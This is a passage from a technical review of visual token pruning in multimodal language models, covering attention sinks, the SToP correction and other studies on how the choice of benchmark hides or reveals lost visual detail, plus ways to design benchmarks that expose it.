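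If those counts are per video, sinks would make up 61% of the roughly 627 tokens the model keeps at 10% retention without the temporal step, and 11% with it. The comparison is partly circular, though, because Kim and colleagues defined sinks for this count as the 10% of tokens that pruning selected most often. If they took that ranking from the version without temporal pruning, that version was bound to contain more sinks. The definition could also count a presenter's face as a sink if it stays in one place throughout a clip.

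Removing the temporal step changes more than the number of sinks, so the fall from 384 to 66 can't show by itself that sinks caused the damage. Kim and colleagues therefore randomly removed some of the sinks from the tokens VisionZip had selected and replaced them with the tokens ranked next by attention. The more sinks they replaced, the smaller the loss on the hallucination test, and the multiple-choice score improved as well.

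Kim and colleagues also tested a pruning method that groups similar patches and doesn't use attention. With 10% of the tokens, it lost 6.5% on EventHallusion and VideoComp, while VisionZip, which ranks tokens by attention, lost 15.9%. With 15% of the tokens, the two methods were level. Ranking by attention was a disadvantage only when few tokens were kept, as the crowding explanation predicts.

#### Inert or harmful

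Sinks could hurt performance by misleading the model, or they could be useless and merely take up room. To find out which, Kim and colleagues deleted sinks from VisionZip's selection without replacing them. If sinks misled the model, deleting them should have helped, but the model did about as well as before with half or three quarters of them gone. Only replacing the deleted sinks with other tokens reduced the performance loss substantially.

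This supports the view that sinks are inert and that the harm comes from what is missing. It counts against a stronger claim elsewhere in the same paper, that surviving sinks distort the model's visual evidence.

*What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?* (2026) reports a similar result for visual tokens that act as sinks inside the language model. Removing them at the input caused no measurable drop in performance, and the attention they had received moved to tokens in the system prompt.

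Other studies found that some sinks do carry information. *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (2023) examined tokens with unusually large values in image encoders. Classifiers identified images much more accurately from one of these tokens than from an ordinary token, but these tokens had lost information about their own patch. *To Sink or Not to Sink* (2025) likewise concluded that the encoder's sinks hold coarse, high-level context and significantly affect a model's output. *CAPA* (2026) divides visual sinks into two groups by how much they contribute to later representations, and treats only the low-contribution group as safe to discard.

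These findings suggest another reason why pruned models do better on coarse tests. If a sink summarises the whole scene, a selection full of sinks could still let the model answer a question about the setting while losing details such as those of a hand. The deletion experiment doesn't rule this out because it was designed to measure fine-grained understanding. But replacing sinks improved multiple-choice scores too, so any summary they contain was less useful than the patches they displaced.

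In *SinkPruner*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested a compromise on images, averaging the 1% of tokens with the largest values into one token instead of deleting them. This scored 61.6 on MMBench, a general image benchmark, compared with 60.2 for deletion and 59.9 for leaving those tokens in the pool. An image in LLaVA-1.5 has 576 tokens, so 1% is about six. Six tokens would take up 9% of the places if pruning kept 64 tokens and 19% if it kept 32, so a few sinks matter more as pruning becomes more severe.

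### The sink score and the corrected rule

Kim and colleagues' remedy, called SToP (Sink-Token-aware Pruning), lowers the rank of positions that attract attention throughout the video. Let A(i, t) be the attention that position i receives in frame t. The method adds this up over all T frames,

S(i) = A(i, 1) + A(i, 2) + … + A(i, T),

raises the sum to a power w, and rescales the result so that the lowest position gets 0 and the highest gets 1:

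s(i) = (S(i)^w − min) / (max − min).

Here min and max are the smallest and largest values of S(i)^w in the video. The result is the sink score. Kim and colleagues set w to 1.1, which slightly sharpens the contrast between sinks and other positions. Spatial pruning then ranks tokens by a corrected attention,

A′(i, t) = A(i, t) − μ·s(i),

where μ controls the size of the penalty and is 0.03 for VisionZip. For methods that also prune over time, SToP adds a multiple of s(i) to the similarity between neighbouring frames, so that a sink passes the threshold for merging more easily.

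An invented ten-frame clip shows what the rule does. The least-attended patch receives 0.001 in every frame, and w is 1 for simplicity.

| Patch | Attention | Sink score | Corrected attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blank wall | 0.050 in every frame | 1.00 | 0.020 |
| Face of a person sitting still | 0.040 in every frame | 0.80 | 0.016 |
| Hand | 0.030 in one frame, 0.005 in the others | 0.13 | 0.026 in that one frame |

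Before the correction, the hand ranks below the wall and the face even in its most prominent frame, and afterwards it ranks above both. But the rule penalises whatever persists, whether or not it is meaningful, so it penalises the still face almost as heavily as the wall. This is a drawback when the important object stays in one place. Losses on EventHallusion grew again when Kim and colleagues raised μ above 0.03, which they attribute to the penalty suppressing useful tokens.

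### How much the correction recovers

With 10% of the tokens, SToP reduced the drop rates of all three methods to which Kim and colleagues applied it:

| Method | Multiple-choice set | With SToP | Fine-grained set | With SToP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VisionZip | 7.36% | 3.34% | 16.79% | 6.87% |
| FastVID | 5.12% | 2.90% | 15.69% | 6.32% |
| HoliTom | 3.21% | 2.02% | 6.22% | 4.80% |

With SToP, VisionZip recovered most of its losses on EventHallusion. Its correct yes/no answers rose from 206 to 247, compared with 259 for the full model, and its correct descriptions rose from 85 to 109, compared with the full model's 117. On this benchmark, VisionZip with SToP and 16 frames beat plain VisionZip with 64 frames, which kept four times as many tokens. HoliTom gained less, as would be expected if its temporal step had already removed most of the sinks.

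A cruder remedy, discarding the 10% of tokens with the highest attention in each frame and then running VisionZip on the rest, also improved on VisionZip alone, though by less than SToP did. VisionZip normally keeps those tokens first, so this is good evidence that its ranking was the problem.

The recovery also complicates the case against multiple-choice tests, because a researcher using only those tests could still have seen that SToP helped. It removed 59% of VisionZip's loss on the fine-grained set and 55% of its loss on the multiple-choice set. *Tango* found the weakness in attention-based selection on a coarse benchmark, Video-MME, where keeping the tokens with the highest average attention scored 52.7% and sampling tokens uniformly scored 55.3%. The benchmark understated the damage, but comparing the method with a simple baseline still revealed a problem.

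SToP's advantage is probably somewhat inflated. Kim and colleagues show that their settings for μ and w are the best ones on EventHallusion, but they also report results on that benchmark. For HoliTom, they searched 16 combinations of settings at each retention ratio. With 10% of the tokens, HoliTom gained seven yes/no answers and nine descriptions, and trying many settings on a small test can produce such a gain by chance. VisionZip's gain of 41 yes/no answers is much harder to explain that way, and VisionZip also improved on VideoComp and VCG-Bench.

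### Results on ARGUS and Qwen2.5-VL

Kim and colleagues also ran pruned models on the captioning test *ARGUS*, where lower is better for both hallucination and omission.

| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | Hallucination | Omission |
|---|---|---|
| All tokens | 55.08 | 73.30 |
| VisionZip, 10% | 56.19 | 80.57 |
| VisionZip with SToP, 10% | 52.42 | 77.29 |
| FastVID, 10% | 51.54 | 79.01 |
| FastVID with SToP, 10% | 51.96 | 75.98 |

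Pruning mainly made the captions less complete. Omission rose by 7.3 points with VisionZip and 5.7 with FastVID, but hallucination rose by only 1.1 points with VisionZip and fell by 3.5 with FastVID. Judged by hallucination alone, FastVID would have seemed to improve the model. SToP reduced omission for both methods. Kim and colleagues write that it also reduced hallucination for both, but their figures show a slight increase for FastVID.

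The losses were smaller on Qwen2.5-VL, a newer model than LLaVA-OneVision. With 10% of the tokens kept, VisionZip lowered Qwen2.5-VL's combined EventHallusion score from 51.2% to 45.3%, a relative loss of 12%, and FastVID lowered it to 46.1%, a relative loss of 10%. On LLaVA-OneVision-7B, the relative losses were 23% and 21%. Kim and colleagues suggest that Qwen2.5-VL has fewer sinks left to displace other tokens because it already merges visual tokens before they reach the language model.

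SToP raised the Qwen2.5-VL scores by 1.7 points for VisionZip and 1.1 for FastVID. Those gains amount to about 12 and 8 of the benchmark's 711 items. A single score has a standard error of 1.9 points, so both gains could easily be noise.

The evidence for large hidden losses therefore comes mostly from two older seven-billion-parameter models under severe pruning, in a study that also proposed a remedy. The losses shrink quickly with milder pruning. When LLaVA-OneVision-7B kept 20% of its tokens instead of 10%, VisionZip's drop rate on the fine-grained set fell from 16.8% to 4.9% without correction for sinks, and HoliTom's fell from 6.2% to 2.4%.

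## Other studies in which the choice of test changed the verdict, or did not

In December 2024, before Kim and colleagues studied pruned video models, Endo and colleagues examined FastV, a pruning method that ranks visual tokens by the attention they receive from the last text token. An image model pruned with FastV still scored well on most tests but was almost useless on a few. Only some later studies found similar splits. Most of these later studies used still images, so they are only indirect evidence about video.

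### A localisation failure that most image tests missed

Endo and colleagues combined the SigLIP encoder with the language model Llama 2 7B and used FastV to discard 75% of the visual tokens after the third layer. The score fell by 4.8% on POPE, a hallucination test of yes/no questions about whether an object is in the picture. It fell by 7.7% on GQA, which has open-ended questions about objects and their positions, and by 3.7% on a counting test. On four localisation tests, in which the model must mark the object a phrase describes, it fell by 86% to 91%. Correcting for guessing raises the POPE loss to about 11%, still far below the losses on localisation.

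The cause is how the language model handles position. Visual tokens enter it row by row, from the top left of the picture to the bottom right, and the question follows them. Rotary position embedding (RoPE), which marks each token's place in the sequence, tends to weaken attention between distant tokens. The bottom rows are closest to the last text token, so it attends to them more, whatever they show. On average, the tokens that FastV kept lay 80.7% of the way down the picture, compared with 50% for an even selection.

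To test this explanation, Endo and colleagues left RoPE out of the ranking. They also tried a plain grid that keeps every second patch in each direction. The unpruned scores in the table are inferred from their published losses.

| Tokens kept after layer 3 | Localisation, average | POPE | GQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | about 53 | 87.4 | 63.3 |
| FastV | 5.9 | 83.2 | 58.4 |
| FastV, ranking without RoPE | 16.7 | 85.2 | 61.2 |
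| Plain grid | 28.0 | 85.2 | 61.8 |

Leaving out RoPE almost tripled the localisation score, so position bias was a large part of the problem. But the grid, which has no such bias, still lost nearly half of the unpruned score, so there must be another cause as well.

Endo and colleagues considered two reasons why the other scores held up. Information from the top of the picture might have reached the surviving tokens during the first three layers, or the questions might be answerable without it. They reran the model with the discarded tokens removed before the language model, so they could not pass on information there. The scores hardly changed, which supports the second explanation. However, the image encoder had already mixed information between patches, so a token from the bottom of the picture may carry a rough summary of the top. Either way, answering the questions didn't require much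 detail from the part that FastV discarded.

A text-only control didn't expose this weakness. Scores fell substantially without visual tokens on every test except VizWiz and AI2D, so most of the tests do require vision. But the control only compares seeing the whole picture with seeing none of it. The bottom of a kitchen photograph may show a tiled floor, table legs and a dog's bowl, which is enough to answer many questions about the scene. If a model can pass a test with such a partial view, its score will still drop sharply when all the visual tokens are removed.

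Text supplied in the prompt can also hide damage. FastV lost 42% on TextVQA, a benchmark of questions about writing in photographs. Earlier studies had reported much smaller losses, but Endo and colleagues point out that the prompts in those studies included machine-read text from the image. The model could then answer from the prompt without reading the picture.

### Random dropping as a competitor

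*Token Pruning in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Wen, Gao and colleagues, 2025) compared FastV and SparseVLM, which use the question to rank tokens, with two baselines that do no ranking: dropping tokens at random and averaging neighbouring tokens. With a quarter of its tokens, LLaVA-1.5-7B kept 96.4% of its average score on eight general image tests under averaging, 95.0% under random dropping, 93.5% under SparseVLM and 89.8% under FastV.

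General tests were therefore enough to show a problem with FastV once the comparison included a simple baseline. Localisation tests led to the same verdict on FastV but a very different one on SparseVLM, which had looked better than FastV on the general tests. With 22% of the tokens kept, average precision fell from 57.8% to 23.2% with random dropping, 18.8% with FastV and 4.8% with SparseVLM.

Wen and colleagues report localisation losses of 77% to 95%, but they treat the average precision as a percentage of the unpruned score. Measured against the actual unpruned average, the losses are 60% to 92%, still far larger than on any general average.

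They also forced FastV to keep the same number of tokens in every part of the picture. With a quarter of the tokens, its POPE score rose from 71.8 to 80.3, which supports the explanation based on position. But its TextVQA score fell from 53.6 to 50.8, perhaps because writing often fills only a small part of a picture and an even spread wastes tokens elsewhere.

### When a smaller picture beats pruning

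Liao, Wang and colleagues (October 2025) used an even simpler baseline in *Are We Using the Right Benchmark*. They shrank the picture before encoding it, so that it produced as few tokens as a pruned one. On Qwen2-VL-7B, which accepts pictures of almost any size, they compared shrinking with four elaborate methods: FastV, VisionZip, DART (which removes near-duplicate tokens) and PruMerge+ (which selects tokens by attention in the encoder and merges the rest into them).

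These are the results after each method removed 93.75% of the tokens:

| Test | All tokens | Smaller picture | Best of the four methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMBench, general multiple choice | 78.9 | 66.4 | 57.1 (FastV) |
| GQA, objects and relations | 62.3 | 52.6 | 49.2 (DART) |
| POPE, presence of objects | 88.4 | 79.5 | 80.2 (VisionZip) |
| OCRBench, reading text | 80.7 | 40.3 | 33.7 (DART) |
| ChartQA, reading charts | 81.6 | 12.7 | 30.0 (PruMerge+) |

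On MMBench, using the smaller picture scores at least 9 points higher than every elaborate method. The paper's text suggests a larger lead because it lists DART, at 53.4, as the closest rival, but FastV scores 57.1 in the table.

The verdict reverses on charts. At this pruning rate, the smaller picture has a quarter of its original width and height, so a label 12 pixels high shrinks to 3 pixels and becomes illegible. A pruning method that selects the right patches keeps them at full resolution. The reversal also depends on the pruning rate. With 75% of the tokens removed, the smaller picture scored 65.0 on ChartQA, and only VisionZip did better, at 66.9.

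Liao and colleagues conclude that elaborate methods are worth using when a task needs fine detail. The OCRBench results count against that conclusion, because reading text needs fine detail and the smaller picture still did better at every rate except the highest, 99%.

Two later image studies confirm that general tests understate the damage to reading. In *S²Prune* (2026), FastV cut the number of tokens in LLaVA-OneVision-7B from 729 to 160. The model's MMBench score fell 7%, from 85.4 to 79.7, while its OCRBench score halved, from 49.7 to 24.9. In *When Text Matters* (2026), Kang, Park and colleagues removed 80% of the tokens from Qwen3-VL-4B with five existing methods. The model lost 5% to 8% on MMMU, a test of general multimodal reasoning, and 24% to 65% on ChartQA.

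### A filter made from one method's mistakes

Liao and colleagues then turned the smaller picture into a filter, VTC-Bench, which can reduce any existing benchmark to its harder questions:

1. Keep the questions that Qwen2-VL-7B answers correctly from the full picture.
2. Ask them again with a picture shrunk to the chosen rate.
3. Score the pruning methods only on the questions that the model now gets wrong.

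The filter can reveal differences between methods with the same overall score. With 93.75% of the tokens removed, FastV and VisionZip both scored 49.0 on GQA. On the filtered questions, VisionZip scored 41.0% and FastV 35.7%. On the questions answered correctly from the smaller picture, FastV was slightly ahead, at 81.4% against 79.0%.

The filtered questions can't show that the elaborate methods beat downsampling, though Liao and colleagues use them that way. Downsampling scores zero on these questions by definition, so any method that makes different mistakes will score higher.

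Keeping only the questions FastV gets wrong would favour downsampling in the same way. Suppose the full model answers 1,000 MMBench questions correctly and downsampling then fails on 100 of them. At the published rates for 75% removal, FastV correctly answers 45 of those 100 and 863 of the other 900, so it fails on 92 questions. On those 92, downsampling would get 37 right, a score of 40%, and FastV would score zero.

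The same bias affects comparisons between pruning methods. A method that blurs the picture much as downsampling does will tend to fail on the same questions, so its filtered score falls because of that resemblance as well as because of lost detail. Liao and colleagues acknowledge that relying on one model and one filtering method limits the framework. Guessing is also a problem. After methods removed 99% of the tokens, their filtered POPE scores ranged from 41.5% to 53.6%, not far from the 50% expected from random yes-or-no answers.

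### Finding events and describing them in video

*VidToC*, from November 2026, is the closest of these studies to the question about video. In it, Xiao, Xu and colleagues trained a model from SigLIP and the language model Qwen2.5-7B, then inserted different compression methods without retraining it. Each method kept a sixteenth of the visual tokens, or 512 of the 8,192 from a 32-frame video.

They used three kinds of test. Video-MME has general multiple-choice questions. On Charades, the model reads a description of an event and gives its start and end times. The score is the overlap between the predicted and true intervals, divided by the total time they cover. If an event lasts from second 10 to second 20 and the model answers 15 to 25, the score is 5/15, or 33%. On VDC, the model writes detailed captions, and Llama 3.1-8B grades them.

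| Tokens kept | Video-MME | Charades | VDC |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 60.19 | 33.83 | 44.74 |
| Evenly spaced | 54.07 | 17.29 | 42.20 |
| Centre of each four-by-four window | 54.70 | 18.08 | 40.58 |
| Highest attention in the encoder | 51.74 | 29.21 | 36.64 |

Keeping the centre of each window scores 3 points higher than selection by attention on Video-MME, or about 80 questions, but 11 points lower on Charades. A researcher who relied on Video-MME would choose the method that is much worse at finding events.

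The caption results contradict the Charades results, however. Even spacing lowered the caption score by only 6%, while selection by attention lowered it by 18%. Two tests that both seem to demand detail therefore lead to opposite conclusions about the same rule. Kim and colleagues' results for VisionZip, which also selects by attention, agree with the caption results.

The two tasks probably need different parts of the video. A detailed caption has to mention things from all over the frame, so coverage helps. To find when someone opens a door, a model mostly needs the tokens that show the person and the door. When Xiao and colleagues mixed attention with a rule that favours varied tokens, captions got steadily worse as attention's share of the mix rose, while Charades scores generally improved, though a mixture was sometimes best.

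The same split exists within Video-MME. As the share of attention rose, scores fell on reading text, recognising objects, perceiving their attributes and judging spatial relations. Scores on action recognition and temporal reasoning held steady or rose slightly. The overall score combines these trends and shows a mild decline.

Charades also has weaknesses as a measure of detail. A second model in the study, built on the hybrid language model Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2, scored between 13.9 and 16.8 under every compression method. This narrow range suggests that a model can score about 14 with little idea of when the event happens. If so, the first model lost about four fifths of its real ability to find events under the window rule, and about a quarter under selection by attention.

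The score also depends on how the software numbers the remaining tokens. When Xiao and colleagues numbered them consecutively instead of keeping their original positions, selection by attention scored about 10 points lower on Charades. Renumbering left the visual detail in the tokens unchanged but removed information about when each one occurred.

### What fine-tuning changes

All these scores come from models that were not trained on compressed input. Xiao and colleagues also fine-tuned the model separately with each compression method applied, which typically took about two days per method on eight H200 processors.

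| Tokens kept, after fine-tuning | Video-MME | Charades | VDC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centre of each window | 57.56 | 29.68 | 43.38 |
| Highest attention in the encoder | 55.37 | 30.24 | 41.20 |
| Average of each window | 58.19 | 31.05 | 43.52 |

The 11-point gap on Charades shrank to 0.6 points, which is small enough to be chance, since each result comes from a single training run. The window rule had evidently preserved much of the information needed to find events, but the original model couldn't use it in that form.

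Averaging is a more extreme case. A model that received the average of each window scored 17.96% on Video-MME before fine-tuning, below the 25% expected from guessing, because 70% of its replies contained corrupted text. After fine-tuning, it was among the best. A low score without fine-tuning can therefore mean that the compressed tokens are unfamiliar to the model rather than lacking in detail.

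Fine-tuning didn't narrow every gap between methods. For the Nemotron model, Charades scores spread out to between 25.8 and 30.9, probably because before fine-tuning all the methods had scored close to the floor.

Image studies that include training sometimes report no overall loss. In *FlowCut*, Tong, Jin and colleagues (2025) trained LLaVA-1.5-7B with a third of its visual tokens, and it reached 101.1% of the original average over ten tests. Most of the gain came from one test, MM-Vet, and the other nine averaged 100.3%. *LearnPrunerV2* (2026) reports an average above 100% for Qwen2.5-VL after trained modules removed 66.7% or 77.8% of its tokens. Such averages can still hide losses on particular skills, but they show that results for pruning without retraining are not an upper limit for compressed models.

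### Evidence that pruning can reduce hallucination

Some researchers argue that discarding tokens makes models more faithful to the picture, because irrelevant tokens mislead them. *SeeMe* (2026) describes a method based on this idea. At a middle layer of the language model, the method keeps the 5% of visual tokens that receive the most attention from the text, then adds a few dozen new tokens made by blending similar patches from the original picture.

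With this method, LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy rose from 85.2% to 86.1% on one set of POPE questions and from 71.5% to 72.7% on AMBER, whose questions also cover attributes and relations. Across four models and three sets of images, the gains on POPE ranged from 0 to 1.2 points.

Pruning alone, at layers 12 to 14, also consistently beat the unpruned score of 1,491.6 on the perception part of MME, another general image test. Some of this gain may be luck, since it comes from trying eight layers and four retention ratios on MME itself, but the gain held at neighbouring layers.

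The evidence from FlowCut is weaker. When Tong and colleagues removed two thirds of LLaVA-1.5-7B's tokens without retraining, its POPE score rose from 85.9 to 86.1, but the same method lowered the scores of LLaVA-NeXT-7B and Qwen2-VL-7B. Tong and colleagues also show pictures where the pruned model answers correctly and the full model doesn't. Compression usually makes some wrong answers right and some right answers wrong, so a few corrected answers don't show that the model hallucinates less overall. The paper presents the idea that pruning reduces hallucination as a question for future work.

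There is also evidence against the explanation that discarded tokens are misleading noise. Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Redundant Tokens Are Alike*, sorted LLaVA-1.5-7B's visual tokens by their apparent role. One large group, the "dead" tokens, looks nearly the same across images and has no clear meaning. Pruning methods that discarded more dead tokens didn't consistently score better, and protecting these tokens sometimes raised scores.

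POPE itself gives very different impressions of pruning from one study to the next:

| Study | Model | Tokens removed | All tokens | FastV | Another method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liao and colleagues | Qwen2-VL-7B | 75% | 88.4 | 84.5 | 86.2 (smaller picture) |
| Endo and colleagues | SigLIP with Llama 2 7B | 75% | 87.4 | 83.2 | 85.2 (plain grid) |
| Wen and colleagues | LLaVA-1.5-7B | 75% | 85.9 | 71.8 | 79.4 (random) |
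| Tong and colleagues | LLaVA-1.5-7B | 78% | 85.9 | 59.6 | 85.2 (FlowCut) |

FastV's loss on POPE ranges from 4% to 31%. The last two rows use the same model and nearly the same rate, so much of the difference between them must come from the software or the scoring. Some studies report POPE as accuracy and others as an F1 score, which falls sharply if a model starts answering "no" too often. POPE seems too coarse to detect the damage in the first two studies but shows it clearly in the last two. The size of a loss on POPE therefore means little without a comparison method run in the same set-up.

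### Layer, pruning rate or kind of test

The layer at which pruning happens explains much of the apparent conflict. SeeMe prunes LLaVA-1.5-7B at layer 14 of 32, by which point the text tokens have had many layers to take up information from the whole picture. Endo and colleagues found that FastV nearly destroyed localisation when it pruned after layer 3, but did little harm, even to localisation, when it pruned after layer 16.

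Kang and colleagues covered parts of an image to find which ones the right answer depended on, then compared the result with the attention from the question. The two agreed poorly in early layers and much better in intermediate ones. With 80% of tokens pruned and the total amount of visual-token processing held equal, making the final selection halfway through the model preserved 92.8% of its performance, averaged over three models, compared with 84.9% a quarter of the way through and 90.7% three quarters of the way through.

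Pruning late saves less, however. In SeeMe, all 576 visual tokens pass through more than a third of the layers before pruning leaves about 83, so roughly half of the visual-token processing remains. Prefill time falls by only 10%. *VidToC* and the video tests by Kim and colleagues made much deeper cuts, so SeeMe's gains don't contradict the losses in those studies.

The pruning rate also matters. When SeeMe pruned at layer 10 and added no new tokens, it scored 1,496.3 on MME with half the tokens kept, slightly above the unpruned model. With 5% kept, it scored 1,325.4, a loss of 11%. FlowCut's small gain on POPE became a small loss when it removed 78% of the tokens, and its score fell to 80.2 when it removed 89%.

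The kind of test probably explains some of the rest. POPE questions and many of those in AMBER ask whether something is in the picture, which a model can often judge from the setting and a rough view of the objects. SeeMe's evaluation doesn't include localisation, charts or detailed captions, so a loss of detail could have gone unnoticed. Kim and colleagues saw something similar in video captions, where FastVID made hallucinations less common but omissions more common. None of these studies varied the layer, the rate and the kind of test together, so it remains uncertain how much each contributes.

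Even at a fixed pruning rate, the loss depends on which tokens are kept. *How Much Can We Prune?* (Cho, Borse and colleagues, 2026) estimated how much better that choice could be. For each image, GPT-5.6-SOL wrote about 34 questions with answers. A search then selected tokens one at a time, always adding the token that made the right answers most probable on a random fifth of those questions.

On separate benchmark questions, these selections did much better than existing pruning methods with the same number of tokens, especially on documents, charts and diagrams. A large loss on ChartQA therefore doesn't prove that the model has too few tokens to read the chart, since a better choice of the same number might preserve the answer. The search takes about half an hour per image on an H100 processor, so it is useful for measuring other methods but not for saving computation. Cho and colleagues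 ran it only on still images.

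## Designing benchmarks and comparisons that expose missing detail

Benchmark designers can delete questions that give away their answers, write harder options, score linked questions together, or search the text for patterns that a model could learn. Each of these methods removes only some coarse cues.

### Deleting questions that models answer without the video

The simplest filter is to run a model without the video and delete the questions it answers correctly. This removes questions whose wording gives away the answer, but only when the filtering model can use those cues.

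*Video-MME-v2* used Gemini 3 Pro as a text-only filter and repeated the check on every revised question. Piercy and colleagues ran Gemini 3.6 Flash on the finished benchmark without video, and it scored 26.7%, where chance is 12.8%. They also tried five simple rules that need no model, such as picking the longest option or the one that shares the most words with the question. The best scored 19.9%.

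Filters that delete the questions a model answers correctly also delete good ones, because a model guessing among four options is right about a quarter of the time. Song and colleagues screened 381,614 questions with two small Qwen3-VL models under five conditions, and deleted any question that a model answered correctly in at least one condition. This removed 76% of the distinct questions. If every question had four options and every guess were independent, random guessing under five conditions would also remove 76% (1 − 0.75⁵) of a flawless benchmark. Models often repeat their guesses, so luck probably explains fewer of the deletions than that, but the 76% doesn't measure how many questions were faulty. Deleting only the questions that a model gets right under several option orders would spare more of the good ones.

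Filtering also ties a benchmark to the weaknesses of the filtering model. On the 840 questions that Song and colleagues finally selected, Qwen3-VL-8B, one of the two filtering models, scored 9.5% with video and 1.4% without it, far below any plausible chance level. This makes the set a poor test of a pruned Qwen3-VL-8B, because damage that made the model's answers more random could raise its score.

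Selecting hard questions can also raise the share with wrong answer keys. Suppose 50 of 1,000 questions have a wrong key, and a strong model answers 90% of the other questions correctly but agrees with a wrong key only 10% of the time. Keeping only the questions it misses leaves 95 with correct keys and 45 with wrong ones, so the share of wrong keys rises from 5% to 32%. To guard against this, Song and colleagues had Claude Opus 5 check the answers to the 3,000 hardest candidates against the frames. This check may favour Claude Opus 5, which they also tested, because it removes questions where the model disagrees with the key.

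Wrong answer keys can change which system scores higher, even without filtering. With LVBench's published keys, the agent Gaia scored 1.9 points lower than Gemini 3.6 Flash answering directly. Piercy and colleagues had people correct the keys, and with the corrected keys Gaia scored 1.4 points higher than Flash.

Designers can also keep every question and report more than one score. Feng and colleagues sort questions by type, and *Accuracy Without Grounding* (Lee, 2026) compares the accuracy of twenty models with and without visual evidence. Researchers can repeat either analysis on a newer model, which is harder when questions have been removed from the benchmark.

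### More options and harder distractors

The eight options for each question in *Video-MME-v2* have similar average lengths, and at least one distractor must fit part of the evidence but contradict a specific detail. A model that recognises only the general scene should be prone to choosing that distractor.

Adding options helps only if they are plausible. Without video, Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 26.7%, which is what it would get by guessing among fewer than four options, so it can still rule out about half of each question's options on average from the wording alone.

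Benchmark designers can also add options such as "All are correct" or "None of the above", as Xing and colleagues did in 27% of OmniVCHall's multiple-choice questions. The added option can itself become a cue if it is correct much more or less often than the others.

Option order needs checking too, especially for small models. When Song and colleagues tried eight orders, Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy on a typical benchmark varied by 5 points, and the model changed its answer on 37% of the questions. Piercy and colleagues found that shuffling the options changed Gemini 3.6 Flash's score by at most 1.3 points on any benchmark they tested.

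Harder questions can leave weak models scoring too close to chance to show a loss of perception. LLaVA-Video-7B scores 19.9% on *Video-MME-v2* from frames alone, and its score would fall by only about 7 points if pruning destroyed all of its perception. A benchmark that separates the best models of 2026 can therefore be nearly useless for the small models that researchers use to test pruning.

### Four linked questions per video

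Grouped scoring reduces the reward for isolated lucky answers. *Video-MME-v2* has 800 videos with four linked questions each. Twelve annotators and 50 reviewers spent 3,300 hours on it, about an hour per question.

The four questions in a consistency group test one skill in different ways. For a fitness tutorial, one question might ask about the order of the exercises and another about the order of movements within one exercise. If a model answers N questions correctly, the group scores (N/4)², so two correct answers earn 25% instead of 50%.

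In a coherence group, the questions are steps towards a conclusion. For example, if a character fakes a death, the model must identify the apparent death, notice what contradicts it, explain the deception and then draw the conclusion. The model gets no credit for correct answers after its first mistake.

The scores below include sound or subtitles unless marked otherwise. Piercy and colleagues measured the figures for Gemini 3.6 Flash and random guessing.

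| | Plain accuracy | Grouped score |
|---|---|---|
| People | 94.9% | 90.7 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 68.2% | 51.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 66.1% | 49.4 |
| Seed-2.0-Pro | 60.5% | 43.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, frames only | 56.8% | 38.2 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash, no video | 26.7% | 10.2 |
| Random guessing | 12.8% | 3.5 |

The developers interpret the gap between the two scores as evidence that models are inconsistent across related questions. But most of the gap follows from the scoring rule. If a model answers each question correctly with probability p, independently of the others, its expected score on a consistency group is

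p² + p(1 − p)/4.

For Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy of 66.1%, the formula gives 49.3, and the model's actual score on consistency groups was 50.8. For people, the formula gives 91.3 and the actual score was 91.7, while for GPT-5 the figures are 37.1 and 37.4. This comparison assumes that accuracy is similar in both kinds of group. If the four questions tested a single skill, right answers should cluster, and the actual scores should be well above the formula's. They are only 0.3 to 1.5 points higher, so for these groups the grouped score is mostly plain accuracy on a harsher scale.

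Grouped scoring reduces how much models gain from text cues, but it doesn't remove the cues from the questions. When given no video, Gemini 3.6 Flash keeps 25% of its margin over chance under plain scoring but only 14% under grouped scoring.

A low grouped score can also reflect weak reasoning or missing audio rather than weak vision. A third of the benchmark covers complex reasoning about plots, social situations and physics, and Gemini 3 Pro loses 11.2 points without sound. The frames-only results on the first two levels, which test recognition and change over time, are a better measure of fine-grained perception than the headline score.

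### Training a text-only model on the test set

An ordinary blind test finds only the cues that a model already knows how to use. Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, propose a way to find patterns that a model could learn:

1. Split the benchmark's questions into five parts.
2. Train a text-only model on the questions, options and answers in four parts.
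3. Test it on the fifth part, and repeat until every part has served as the test.
4. Compare its score with the same model's score before training.

Training Qwen2-7B without any video raised its score by 17.9 points on VSI-Bench, a spatial benchmark whose questions mostly come from templates, but by only 4.1 points on Video-MME. One reason for the large gain on VSI-Bench is that "2" is the right answer to more than half of its counting questions.

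The method can find problems that a blind test misses. Before training, the model scored about 25% on both VSI-Bench's multiple-choice questions and MMStar, an image benchmark designed to require vision. Training added 13.6 points on the VSI-Bench questions and 5.4 on MMStar. The procedure took 36 minutes on one H200 processor for VSI-Bench's 5,130 questions, so it is much faster than human review.

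Brown and colleagues then used hand-written rules to remove 54% of VSI-Bench. They tested the result on a version of LLaVA-Video-7B that had trained on similar questions:

| | With video | Without video | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original benchmark | 57.1 | 44.7 | 12.4 |
| After removal | 48.7 | 32.0 | 16.7 |

Removing the same number of questions at random left the gap at 12.4, so the choice of questions mattered. But the rules also changed what the benchmark tests, because they removed 86% of the medium-difficulty questions about relative direction and only 2% of the easy ones.

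The method is poor at detecting questions that a model can answer from what it already knows. On MMMU, training hardly helped, though GPT-4o correctly answered 52.3% of the multiple-choice questions without the image. The method also can't detect visual shortcuts, such as a single frame that reveals the answer, because the trained model never receives frames.

### Whether benchmarks should require motion

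The remedies so far mostly target text. In a position paper at ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, Moezzi, Saleem and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Video LLMs Must Not Ignore the Pixel Dynamics in Plain Sight*, argue that models can do well on video benchmarks without reliably perceiving motion. They describe two failures:

- Static-cue dominance: appearance and setting outweigh what changes over time.
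- Prior-driven temporal hallucination: the model fills in the usual course of events when the motion is subtle or unexpected. Shown a Newton's cradle whose last ball stays still after the impact, Gemini 2.5 Pro described it swinging.

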